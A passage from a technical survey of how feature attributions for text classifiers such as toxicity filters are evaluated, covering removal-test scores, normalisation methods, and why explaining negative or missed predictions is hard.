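f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four features are 1, both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the features of f₁ from the most to the least important lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model gets a better comprehensiveness score only because it relies on fewer features.

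Interactions between words also affect the score. If either of two insults is enough to trigger a filter, even the best ranking scores lower than it would if both were required.

Edin and colleagues then tried every possible order of removal on very short restaurant and business reviews. The highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Their solution is to rescale each score by the attainable range for that model and text:

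normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For longer texts, they estimate the limits with a search similar to Zhou and Shah's. This search takes about a minute for a 100-word text on BERT and ten minutes for a 512-token text, but models trained on news articles needed a much larger search.

Normalisation changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between original and normalised scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods on the same model. For models, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 on comprehensiveness and from 0.43 to 1.0 on sufficiency.

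Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared these scores across models, including those by Resck and colleagues and by Hase and colleagues. In the latter study, LIME's comprehensiveness on yes-or-no questions fell from 0.52 on the ordinary model to 0.36 on the retrained one. The best score found by local search also fell, from 0.73 to 0.48. LIME reached about 71 percent of the best known score on the first model and 76 percent on the second, so its lower score on the retrained model is not evidence that its explanations got worse.

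### Only interventions the model was trained on

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by the company Guide Labs in August 2026, defines faithfulness so that a removal test counts only if the model was trained on that kind of change. This usually rules out zeroed embeddings, random tokens and arbitrary masks, however large their effects.

Guide Labs built an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to meet this condition. In training, the model restores texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked, so it learns to treat a mask as a position with no information. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

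The condition is sensible for anyone designing a new model, but it is too strict as a general rule. It would exclude most tests on most models in use, even when the altered text is itself of interest. For example, a moderator may want to know whether a filter would still flag a comment without a certain word. A model trained with random masking may also have had few training examples with the particular gaps that an attribution creates, such as a comment with every insult removed.

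### Which comparisons still hold

Removal tests are most reliable when they compare two highlights of the same size, for the same prediction by the same model, using the same removal method. Both altered texts are then missing the same number of words, so much of the damage cancels out. Removing a random highlight of that size shows how much damage to expect. The cancellation is imperfect because losing a whole phrase may do more harm than losing scattered words. A small difference between the two highlights is therefore weak evidence unless it persists with another removal method or on a model trained on texts with missing words.

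Comparing two models also requires knowing the range of scores each can attain. Normalising the scores to that range doesn't remove the effect of distribution shift, because the limits also come from texts with words removed. The evidence is weakest for a single explanation with nothing to compare it to. A comprehensiveness score of 0.4 for one comment could mean that the filter relied on the highlighted words, or that it handles comments with missing words badly.

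## Why the usual tests fail on negative predictions

The most reliable removal test compares an explanation's highlight with a random highlight of the same size. This test fails on the harmless comment "Makes sense. Have a good one". The best highlight may be empty, in which case a random highlight of the same size is identical to it. If an explanation does mark something, such as "good one", the comparison still shows little, because the filter classifies the comment as harmless whichever two words are deleted.

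Negative predictions are difficult to test because the absence of an attack is a fact about the whole comment, whereas an attack is in a particular place and can be deleted. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests how language models handle missing information, accepts a negative answer only if the evidence covers everything the question asks about. For a moderator, that is the whole comment. Reading "good one" doesn't rule out an insult elsewhere, so no part of the comment is enough to justify the prediction.

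A removal test can't reproduce this reasoning. When it keeps only "good one", the filter receives a complete two-word comment, with no sign that other words are missing. That comment contains no attack, so a good filter should confidently label it harmless. Almost any harmless fragment therefore gets a high sufficiency score. Removing words from a harmless comment usually leaves a harmless comment, so comprehensiveness is close to zero. Both results are likely however accurate the attribution is. There are exceptions, such as "You are not an idiot", where deleting "not" creates an attack.

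### How human rationales score on removal tests

Carton and colleagues came across this problem while investigating how well human rationales do on removal tests. They used six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Words per text | Share of words marked | Amount marked depends on class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Find personal attacks | 52 | 19% | Yes |
| SST | Sentiment of short film reviews | 19 | 35% | No |
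| Movie | Sentiment of long film reviews | 774 | 11% | No |
| MultiRC | Check an answer against a text | 322 | 23% | No |
| FEVER | Check a claim against Wikipedia | 321 | 24% | No |
| e-SNLI | Decide how two sentences relate | 21 | 25% | Yes |

An algorithm chose the SST highlights using people's sentiment ratings of every phrase in these reviews. It keeps a phrase if its rating is stronger than that of every smaller phrase inside it.

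On each dataset, Carton and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), a recurrent network and RoBERTa. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness by deleting words, and set negative differences to zero to keep both scores between 0 and 1.

Human rationales often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 with RoBERTa, the most accurate model on every dataset, and generally much lower with the simpler models. Their sufficiency, however, was lower with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or the random forest on five of the six datasets, so the same human rationales can score worse with a more accurate model.

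Sometimes the annotators made a mistake. In one comment with two attacks, they marked only one, so removing it left the other in place and comprehensiveness was 0.001. In other cases the rationale was fine but still scored low. For a pair of sentences in which a man "sits" on a couch and "is laying" on it, annotators marked "sits" and "laying", but these words alone had a sufficiency of 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute the low score to the model not having learned that the two words contradict each other.

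Another of their examples is "Makes sense. Have a good one". The annotators marked nothing, and this empty rationale had an almost perfect sufficiency of 0.971 but the worst possible comprehensiveness, 0. This happened because the model's default output, which is what it predicts for an empty text, was "no attack", so it didn't need any words to reach that prediction.

Carton and colleagues then used RoBERTa to compare the classes. Sufficiency was similar across classes on most datasets, but on WikiAttack it was higher for the comments without an attack, although annotators had marked almost nothing in them. Comprehensiveness differed much more between classes, most of all on WikiAttack, where the nearly empty rationales scored very low.

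In the long film reviews, by contrast, the "negative" class does have words to mark. Comprehensiveness was higher for the negative reviews than for the positive, so the usual tests work about as well on a negative review as on a comment with an attack.

In e-SNLI, annotators marked almost 40 percent of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but 16 percent when the pair was neutral. Carton and colleagues consider this another case of evidence through absence. The annotation rules may explain part of the difference, since annotators could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. Comprehensiveness scores were fairly even across the e-SNLI classes, so a short rationale isn't necessarily a problem for the test.

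### The null difference

To allow for the default output, Carton and colleagues measure how much the text as a whole contributes to the prediction. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class on the full text, and p(∅) the probability of the same class on an empty input. Then:

null difference = max(0, p(x) − p(∅))

This is the fall in probability when one removes every word. They use it to rescale both scores for a highlight h:

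normalised sufficiency = [ Suff(h) − Suff(∅) ] / [ 1 − Suff(∅) ]

normalised comprehensiveness = Comp(h) / Comp(x)

Suff(∅) is the sufficiency of an empty highlight, and Comp(x) is the comprehensiveness of a highlight that covers the whole text. Both denominators equal the null difference. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. A normalised sufficiency of 0 means the highlight supports the prediction no better than an empty text, and 1 means the highlight supports the prediction as well as the full text. The calculation needs only one more run of the model, on the empty input, whereas the normalised AOPC of Edin and colleagues requires a search over many removal orders.

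Normalisation removed the puzzling result on WikiAttack. The sufficiency of the no-attack rationales fell far below that of the attack rationales, which makes sense because most no-attack rationales contain few words or none. Normalisation also closed a gap in FEVER, where removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, so that gap probably came from the model's tendency to predict "supported" by default. In the long film reviews, the difference between positive and negative reviews remained, so the default output doesn't explain it.

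A model's default prediction isn't always the most common class in its training data. The three e-SNLI classes are equally frequent, but RoBERTa still learned a strong bias towards "neutral". Finding the default therefore requires running the model on an empty input.

### Two comments worked through

The following example uses invented numbers for the two comments from the beginning. The filter gives an empty comment a 0.95 probability of containing no attack and a 0.05 probability of containing one. Each column shows the probability of the class the filter predicted for the full comment.

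| | Attack, "idiot" marked | No attack, nothing marked | No attack, "good one" marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full comment | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Empty input | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only the highlight | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Highlight removed | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Sufficiency | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.73 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Null difference | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.93 | 0 | 0.50 |
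| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.82 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the attack, the null difference is 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89. An empty highlight has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, so the normalised sufficiency of "idiot" is (0.94 − 0.11) / 0.89 = 0.93. Its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.73 / 0.89 = 0.82. Normalisation hardly changes the conclusion, because the filter's prediction depends almost entirely on the text.

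For the harmless comment, the null difference is only 0.02. The empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.98 before normalisation and scores 0 on everything else. If the empty highlight is the right explanation, its sufficiency score is high for the wrong reason and its other scores are wrong.

Highlighting "good one" raises both normalised scores to 0.5, so a developer comparing the two explanations would choose this one. However, each 0.5 is only a difference of 0.01 divided by 0.02. If the probability without "good one" were 0.95 instead of 0.96, normalised comprehensiveness would be 1, and if it were 0.97, it would be 0. The same 0.01 change in probability for the attack comment would move its score by only about 0.01.

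Such small changes are common. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep fluctuating. Normalised sufficiency also varied most from text to text on WikiAttack and e-SNLI, the two datasets where the amount of text marked depends on the class.

Their logistic regression on SST shows that small null differences can inflate the scores. The model was rarely confident, often giving its predicted class a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, so the null differences were small. After normalisation, human rationales appeared to have very high comprehensiveness.

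The normalised scores are undefined when the null difference is zero, because both formulas divide by it. Suppose the filter gives "I was an idiot, sorry" a 0.80 probability of containing no attack. That is less than the 0.95 it gives an empty comment, so the null difference is zero. A developer would most like to know why the filter made the right decision on harmless comments like this one, which contain suspicious words.

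Heat maps of negative predictions can also mislead. With a complete method, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values, and an empty baseline, the scores of the six words in "Makes sense. Have a good one" add up to 0.02. A word can score higher than that only if others score below zero. If the software scales its colours so that the highest-scoring word is always dark, the heat map will look as decisive as the one for the attack, although there is almost nothing to explain.

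Averages over a whole dataset hide these differences. If half of the comments are like the attack, with a comprehensiveness of 0.73, and half are like the harmless comment with an empty highlight, with a comprehensiveness of 0, the average is 0.37. If only 9 percent are attacks, the average is 0.07. The filter and its explanations are the same in both cases, so a single average over all predictions partly reflects the share of attacks in the dataset.

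Carton and colleagues also tested human rationales without using the model's probabilities. They trained RoBERTa on the marked words alone and measured its accuracy, which improved on the long film reviews and e-SNLI but not on WikiAttack. The WikiAttack result is surprising because a comment with no attack should have no marked words, and the empty text should reveal its label. One reason may be that the labels and highlights came from different annotators, who sometimes disagreed. The result is also less certain than the others because only 1,049 comments had highlights.

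Another test randomly deletes a growing share of the marked words. If sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness falls quickly, the highlight contains several words that would each be enough for the prediction. This kind of redundancy appeared in WikiAttack and both sets of film reviews. This test also has nothing to delete when the highlight is empty.

### Scoring against an empty human rationale

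Comparison with human rationales avoids the default output, but it fails when the annotator marked no words. Recall is then 0/0, which is undefined. Precision is 0 if the explanation marks any word and 0/0 if it doesn't, and the same is true of IoU. AUPRC is also undefined, because it is calculated from the recall at every cut-off.

Researchers therefore have to invent a rule for scoring empty rationales. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which 91 teams tried to find the toxic parts of online comments. If the human rationale was empty, a system got an F1 of 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything, so marking one harmless word got the same score as marking the whole comment.

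This rule affected the results considerably. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) report that 19.7 percent of the competition's test comments have an empty human rationale. A system that always marked something could therefore score at most 80.3 percent, while one that never marked anything would score 19.7 percent. The winning team scored 70.8 percent, and random marking scored 12.2 percent. Many teams reported that their systems did extremely badly on the comments with empty rationales.

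A comment with an empty rationale could still be toxic. The competition used only comments that a majority of earlier raters had called toxic. Annotators were instructed to mark nothing if they thought a comment was not toxic or if they thought all of it was. Pavlopoulos and colleagues then kept only the characters that a majority had marked, so disagreement could also produce an empty rationale. The comment "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." has an empty rationale, so an explanation that highlights "despicable piece of trash" gets a score of 0.

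The opposite problem arises when most texts are harmless. Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) built *ToxiSpanSE*, a tool that marks toxic words in programmers' comments on each other's code. They split 19,651 comments into 39,438 sentences, of which 5,465 contain marked words. Under the competition's rule, a tool that marked nothing would get an average F1 of 0.86 on these sentences. Their headline F1 of 0.88 is much more informative because it covers only the toxic words.

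Schouten and colleagues applied the all-or-nothing rule to normal posts, using HateXplain and four attribution methods for a BERT classifier. The methods mark every word whose score is above a threshold. The human rationale for a normal post is always empty, so the average F1 for normal posts is the share of them in which the method marked nothing. The table shows the F1, in percent, for toxic posts and then for normal posts.

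| Method | Threshold chosen on toxic posts only | Threshold chosen on both | Highlight blank if the classifier predicts "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 / 7.0 | 34.3 / 40.2 | 46.7 / 81.3 |
| Gradients | 44.1 / 5.5 | 30.1 / 44.6 | 36.0 / 82.7 |
| LIME | 40.6 / 0.3 | 30.7 / 36.3 | 37.4 / 81.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 27.3 / 4.9 | 21.1 / 48.8 | 21.6 / 81.7 |

With the first threshold, LIME marked at least one word in 99.7 percent of normal posts, probably because Schouten and colleagues rescaled the scores in each post to add up to 1. In a ten-word post, the top word must then score at least 0.1, even if all the original scores were tiny. Rescaling therefore discards the original size of the scores, which would show whether there was anything to mark.

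Changing the threshold raised the F1 of integrated gradients from 7.0 to 40.2 on normal posts but lowered it from 54.0 to 34.3 on toxic posts. The attribution method was the same, so much of the F1 depends on how attribution values are turned into highlights.

For the last column, the software removes the highlight whenever the classifier predicts that a post is normal. All four methods score between 81 and 83 percent on normal posts, as do most of the other systems in the study, including simple lists of toxic words. These scores mainly measure how often the classifier recognises a normal post. They contain almost no information about the attributions, which the software has discarded.

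### How evaluations leave negative predictions out

Most studies avoid these problems by leaving negative predictions out. HateXplain has no rationales for normal posts, although they are the largest class, with 7,814 posts compared with 5,935 hateful and 5,480 offensive ones. To train models on normal posts too, Mathew and colleagues gave every word in a normal post the same target attention, such as 0.05 per word in a 20-word post. This is a reasonable way to represent that no word stands out, but no annotator made that judgment.

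Later studies that use the dataset inherit the gap. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network to turn BERT's attention weights into highlights that resemble human rationales. The evaluation used three tasks:

- On HateXplain, Mihaila kept only the hateful and offensive posts.
- On CoLA, where a model judges whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, Mihaila kept only the unacceptable ones.
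- On short film reviews, Mihaila kept both positive and negative reviews.

The omitted classes indicate the absence of abuse or of a grammatical mistake. Mihaila also left out every text that BERT had misclassified, to explain the model's real decisions and not its "error patterns". But wrong predictions are the model's decisions too, and they are often the ones users most need explained.

The network had the highest F1 on all three tasks, for example 0.473 against 0.396 for the next best method on HateXplain. These scores show that it can find the words people mark in posts that BERT has correctly flagged, but not how it handles normal posts. It would always highlight something in those, because the software marks the highest-scoring word even if none scores above the threshold. Mihaila justifies this by assuming that every prediction has some supporting evidence, an assumption that "Makes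 sense. Have a good one" calls into question.

Sarker and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the 3,757 toxic comments and assumed that the others contained nothing to mark. This assumption saved a great deal of work and is probably correct for most of those comments. The two annotators agreed closely on the toxic comments, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, but nobody checked whether annotators would also agree that there was nothing to mark in the rest.

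Studies in which experts rate explanations can have the same gap. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023), in *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, trained language models to find posts that mention symptoms of depression and quote the passages that show them. These quotations are not attributions, but they serve the same purpose as highlights. The models explain only positive predictions because, according to Bao and colleagues, negative predictions matter less to clinicians and explaining them would usually produce a generic statement that the post contains no evidence of a symptom.

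Two psychologists and a speech therapist each rated 209 explanations from one of the models. An explanation counted as relevant if it gave evidence that a symptom was present. The three experts considered 73, 53 and 77 percent relevant. These results are useful for posts that the model has flagged, but the experts were given no negative predictions to judge, and their instructions didn't cover how to judge them.

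### Missed cases

Most seriously, these evaluations leave out the cases a model has missed. A missed attack is a negative prediction, because the filter labels the comment harmless. Suppose 90 of 1,000 comments contain an attack, and the filter flags 72 of them along with 20 harmless comments. It passes the other 908, including 18 attacks. An evaluation limited to correctly flagged attacks covers 72 of the 1,000 decisions and none of the missed attacks.

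Bao and colleagues say that missing a person at risk is far worse than wrongly flagging a healthy one, which makes their decision not to explain negative predictions hard to defend. In the test that supplied explanations to the experts, the model found 209 of the 223 posts with a symptom, so it offered no explanation for the 14 it missed. When they trained the same kind of model on a dataset covering 14 symptoms and tested it on one covering 21, it found only 35 of 72 posts with a symptom, so a clinician would have received no explanation for the other 37. Its overall F1 was still 0.89, because most of the test posts contained no symptom and it classified nearly all of those correctly.

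Applying the usual tests to the missed cases would not solve the problem. Suppose a filter fails to recognise the misspelled insult in "You are an id1ot" and predicts no attack with a probability of 0.96. Deleting "id1ot" hardly changes the output, so a highlight on that word scores close to zero on comprehensiveness, just like a highlight on "good one" in the harmless comment. The scores don't show whether a comment contains no insult or the filter missed one.

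Human rationales do distinguish the two comments, since an annotator would mark "id1ot" in one and nothing in the other. But the filter ignored "id1ot", so a faithful attribution would give it a score near zero, and the explanation would lose points for leaving it out. To notice the mistake, a moderator needs to know both that "id1ot" is an insult and that the filter gave it no weight. Highlighting only the words that support "no attack" doesn't show this.

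## How should a negative prediction be explained and judged?

Suppose a filter passes two comments, the harmless "Makes sense. Have a good one" and the misspelled insult "You are an id1ot". It highlights nothing in either, so a moderator sees the same result for both. Researchers have proposed several ways to explain negative predictions, which differ in how much they would help the moderator tell these comments apart.

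### Explaining only positive predictions

The simplest policy is to leave negative predictions unexplained. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) do this for hate speech detection in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, because it is hard to say why "I would like some coffee" is not hateful. They cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research, in which he argues that people want explanations only for selected and surprising aspects of an event.

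For positive predictions, each word gets two scores. Necessity is roughly how often the prediction changes when the word is replaced. Sufficiency is roughly how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and other words change. For a good classifier, "women" in "I hate women" should have high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, since a text can mention women without being hateful.

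A language model trained on harmless texts writes the replacements, about 100 for each word. Users can read them and decide whether to trust the scores. For "I hate women", the replacements include "I hate crying" and "I hate surprises", which are sensible tests. The replacements vary in quality and get worse as the model fills more gaps in the same sentence.

These scores explain only positive predictions, but they can reveal why a classifier wrongly flags harmless texts. Balkır and colleagues trained six classifiers and tested them on short sentences about women and Muslims. In openly hateful sentences, one classifier had a sufficiency of 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". It wrongly flagged 2 percent of the neutral or friendly sentences about women and 78 percent of those about Muslims.

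Ordinary attributions can hide this difference. Two of the classifiers had nearly the same average Shapley value for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37, but the first wrongly flagged 78 percent of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the second 22 percent. Their sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, reflected the difference. Over all 12 combinations of classifier and group, the correlation with the rate of wrongly flagged sentences works out at 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.76 for Shapley values. Twelve values are too few to be confident about the size of the gap between these correlations.

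This policy still works least well for missed attacks. Miller's argument doesn't justify leaving them unexplained, because whether a prediction is surprising depends on the text as well as the class. A moderator who notices that a filter passed "You are an id1ot" will want to know why, even though nobody needs to know why it passed "I would like some coffee".

### An empty highlight as "nothing found"

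Another option is to give the empty highlight a definite meaning. In the attack filter that Carton and colleagues built in 2018, one network marks words and another predicts from the marked words alone. If no words are marked, the output depends only on a constant in the final layer, the bias term b:

default output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ)

Training normally starts with the bias b close to zero, so the default prediction, with no words highlighted, is about 0.5. An empty highlight then favors neither label, and the filter may have to mark harmless words to reach a confident "no attack". Carton and colleagues set b to −2.94, which lowers the default to 0.05. The filter then predicts "no attack" unless the marked words count as evidence of an attack.

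This only helps if the filter marks all the attacks it can find. Its training also rewards short highlights, so it could stop after the first insult, and 29 percent of the attacking comments contained more than one attack. Carton and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a network that reads only the unmarked words and learns to predict whether the comment contains an attack. The marking network pays a penalty of

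[ adversary's output on the unmarked words − adversary's output on an empty text ]²

The penalty is zero when the unmarked words don't affect the adversary's prediction. The gaps left by marked words would themselves reveal an attack, so during training half of the comments get their gaps from another comment to keep gaps from indicating the label.

To test the filter, 40 students highlighted personal attacks, with about four students reading each comment. The table compares three versions of the filter with the students' majority vote on 540 comments. The last column counts an attack as found if the highlight includes any part of it.

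| Highlights from | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 83% |
| With default of 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 86% |
| With default and adversary | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 87% |
| Average student, compared with the others | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 69% |

Fixing the default raised precision by 10 points and lowered recall by 3. Adding the adversary then raised recall by 9 points without lowering precision. The filter's accuracy was 95 percent in all three versions. Precision and recall measure how well the highlights match the marked words, so they show only indirectly how often harmless comments get an empty highlight.

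The adversary makes an empty highlight more credible, because another network has searched the unmarked text. But both networks learn from the same labelled comments and probably miss many of the same attacks. If neither has learned that "id1ot" is an insult, the penalty will be small and the highlight will stay empty. Even the best version missed 13 percent of the attacks entirely. Carton and colleagues note that it does poorly on sarcasm, such as "an anarchist who supports intellectual property. amazing", which human raters scored 0.3 and the filter scored 0.06.

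A moderator can check an empty highlight by reading the comment. If the comment contains even one attack, the highlight is wrong. But the highlight doesn't show where to look, so checking it takes as long as moderating the comment without a filter.

### Suspicious words and why they don't count

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) discusses a classifier that labels a brain scan "no tumour". Most explanation tools start by ranking the pixels, but no ranking makes sense here because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, which makes every pixel equally important. A radiologist can still explain the result to a colleague by pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why they are not tumours.

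Chockler and Halpern argue that an existing definition of explanation already covers this case. A set of pixels explains "no tumour" if it meets two conditions with high probability:

- When these pixels have their current values, the classifier outputs "no tumour" whatever the rest of the scan looks like.
- Changing some of these pixels, possibly together with others, would make it output "tumour".

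Because tumours are rare, a single pixel can meet both conditions. Almost every scan in which that pixel has its current value is free of tumours, and the pixel could be part of a tumour if its value were different. Removal tests have the same problem with fragments of harmless comments. Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities only for patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring values very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the likely sites. If that is too much to show, the explanation can cover only the most suspicious ones.

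Chockler and Halpern also suggest a simpler explanation for cases where the smallest possible tumour has a known size: a "net" of healthy pixels spaced so closely that no tumour could fit between them. A net doesn't work for insults, because an insult can be a single word and the net would have to include the whole comment. Pointing to suspicious passages works better. For "You are not an idiot", the explanation could show "idiot" as the suspicious word and "not" as the reason it doesn't count, which a moderator can judge quickly. However, Chockler and Halpern report no experiments, and the exact calculation is not feasible for real classifiers.

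*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a practical way to find evidence against a label. Its system selects evidence for each class from the same text. To learn what supports "negative review", one network selects words from negative reviews and a second selects words from positive ones. A third network predicts which kind of review each selection came from, and the second is trained to make the third misclassify its selections.

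Suppose "awful" occurs in 20 percent of negative reviews and 2 percent of positive ones, while "the" occurs in nearly all of both. If the first network selects "the", the rival can copy it in nearly every positive review, but if it selects "awful", the rival can copy it in only 2 percent of them. The first network therefore does best by selecting words typical of negative reviews, and the rival does best by selecting those same words whenever they appear in a positive review.

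Chang and colleagues tested the system on Amazon reviews that list pros and cons separately. When it selected words as evidence against book reviews' overall labels, 72 percent of its selections were correct, but it found only 20 percent of the words it should have. For electronics, the figures were 76 and 14 percent. High precision with low recall is poorly suited to checking negative predictions, because a moderator needs to know that nothing has been overlooked.

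In another test, people saw only the selected words and guessed the sentiment of the review. Evidence for the wrong label counted as a success if people chose that label after reading it. For hotel cleanliness, where reviews are short and rarely mixed, people chose the wrong sentiment 69 percent of the time, but often because the system had selected passages about something other than cleanliness. In a beer review with a positive label for appearance, it selected "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth.

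These mistakes happen partly because the system is trained to select a fixed share of the text. A similar system would probably mark something in "Makes sense. Have a good one" as evidence of an attack. It would need to be able to select nothing to be useful for negative predictions.

The system also learns from labelled texts, not from the classifier whose prediction needs explaining, so its selections do not faithfully explain that classifier. This is an advantage for missed attacks, because a system trained on misspelled insults could point to "id1ot" even though the classifier ignored the word. It is unclear whether moderators would use such hints well, since showing people evidence for and against a prediction had only limited success in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiments.

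### Naming what is missing

Doctors often explain a diagnosis by what the patient doesn't have. Cough, cold and fever could mean flu or pneumonia, but if there is no sputum and there are no chills, flu is more likely. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call such absent features pertinent negatives and describe a way to find them for neural networks. The method searches for the smallest realistic addition δ that would change the predicted class of an input x:

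minimise c × L(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

L is lowest when another class scores clearly higher than the original one. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few features. AE is a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, so the last term penalises additions that look unnatural. For a handwritten 3, the method finds a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5, and the absence of this line is part of the explanation for "3".

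Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge explanations for 45 company invoices that a network had classified as low, medium or high risk. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was a supplier in a high-risk country. The experts accepted 94.7 percent of the pertinent negatives, though confirmation bias may have inflated that figure. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the predicted class every time, as expected, since the method searches for additions that do so.

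Pertinent negatives are most informative when two classes are similar, as with flu and pneumonia. When the classes are very different, Dhurandhar and colleagues expect their number to overwhelm the user. Harmless comments have this problem, since adding any of hundreds of insults would turn "Makes sense. Have a good one" into an attack. Listing those insults would describe what the filter detects in general without explaining this comment.

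*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method for text, called CAT, which inserts, replaces or deletes a few words until the prediction changes. For example, a classifier labels the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" as science and technology. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changes the label to business. CAT also uses classifiers for 42 topics to list the topics that the edit added or removed.

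On 500 texts from each of four datasets, CAT changed every prediction with edits that averaged between 7 and 23 percent of the text's length. Across two studies, 75 participants saw the edited text and guessed the original prediction. They did better with CAT than with two earlier methods. But some of the topics are hard to understand. When CAT changed a sink from "chrome" to "rust colored", it labeled the edit as adding the topic of space.

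Edits could help a moderator distinguish the two comments that the filter passed. The filter would flag the harmless comment only if someone added an unrelated insult, but it may flag "You are an id1ot" after one character is corrected. A moderator who learns that the correct spelling would have been flagged can see at once that the filter missed an attack.

CAT might not find that edit, because it starts with the words that an attribution method ranks as important, and "id1ot" would probably not be among them. A search for missed attacks should therefore also include corrected spellings of low-scoring words. This suggestion is untested, but a developer could easily check it on known misses.

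### Why an attribution marks only what is present

An attribution divides the output among the features of the input, so a missing feature can't receive a score, even though neural networks can respond to its absence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires a negative connection from the concept and a positive signal from somewhere else.

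The problem appears in a small network that separates images with a green pixel from images without one. All the images also contain red and blue pixels, which are unrelated to the class. When an image has no green pixel, integrated gradients attributes the prediction to the red and blue pixels. This is correct in one sense, because these pixels supply the positive signal that a green pixel would have suppressed. But it doesn't show a user that the prediction depended on the absence of green. A heat map that highlights "good one" in a harmless comment could be misleading for the same reason.

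Hesse and colleagues' solution, which they call non-target attribution, is to explain the same output on a different input. When they calculate the attribution for "no green pixel" on an image that contains one, the green pixel gets a negative score. The equivalent for an attack filter is to explain the "no attack" output on comments that contain attacks, where recognised insults should get negative scores.

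To see whether larger image classifiers also encode absences, they looked for image patches that suppress particular neurons. They pasted each patch into a corner of each of the 100 images that most activated the neuron. In one classifier, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 with the suppressing patches, but only to 2.68 with random patches. Since random patches are just as out of place, most of the fall must be due to what the suppressing patches show.

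In another experiment, every benign skin lesion in the training images had a coloured patch next to it, and no malignant lesion did. Earlier methods can discourage a network from treating the patch as evidence for "benign", but a network trained this way still treated it as evidence against "malignant". When the test images had patches beside the malignant lesions instead, the network recognised only 17 percent of those lesions. Training that also used non-target attributions raised this to 43 percent.

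The patch still had a large effect on the new network, which recognised 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch, about twice as many as with one. Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the bias was removed is therefore too strong. They base it on the network's average accuracy on images without patches, which was 81 percent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

All this evidence comes from images, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. The method may also add little for a filter with two classes. The score for "no attack" is usually the score for "attack" with its sign reversed, so explaining "no attack" on an insulting comment gives the explanation for "attack" with the signs reversed. Such explanations show a developer which insults the filter recognises, but not whether a comment it passed contains an insult it doesn't recognise.

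### Asking "why this rather than that?"

Some researchers believe that people naturally explain a decision by contrasting it with an alternative. If so, "Why is this comment harmless rather than an attack?" might be easier to answer than "Why is this comment harmless?" Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested the general idea in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, using 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Some annotators marked the reasons for describing a person as a nurse, for example, while others marked the reasons for describing the person as a nurse rather than a physician.

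The contrastive question led to shorter rationales, averaging 4 marked words instead of 8. But annotators who answered different questions agreed with each other about as well as those who answered the same one. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain by contrast unless someone asks them to.

They then made the same comparison for attributions. An ordinary attribution explains the score y of the predicted class, while a contrastive one explains the difference between this score and the score of the alternative:

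contrastive target = y(predicted class) − y(alternative)

In two-class sentiment analysis, the contrastive and ordinary highlights were almost identical, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99. This is expected if the two class scores are opposites. For example, if "no attack" scores 3 and "attack" scores −3, the difference is 6, so each word's attribution doubles and the ranking stays the same. For an attack filter, the contrastive question therefore gives the same highlight as the ordinary one.

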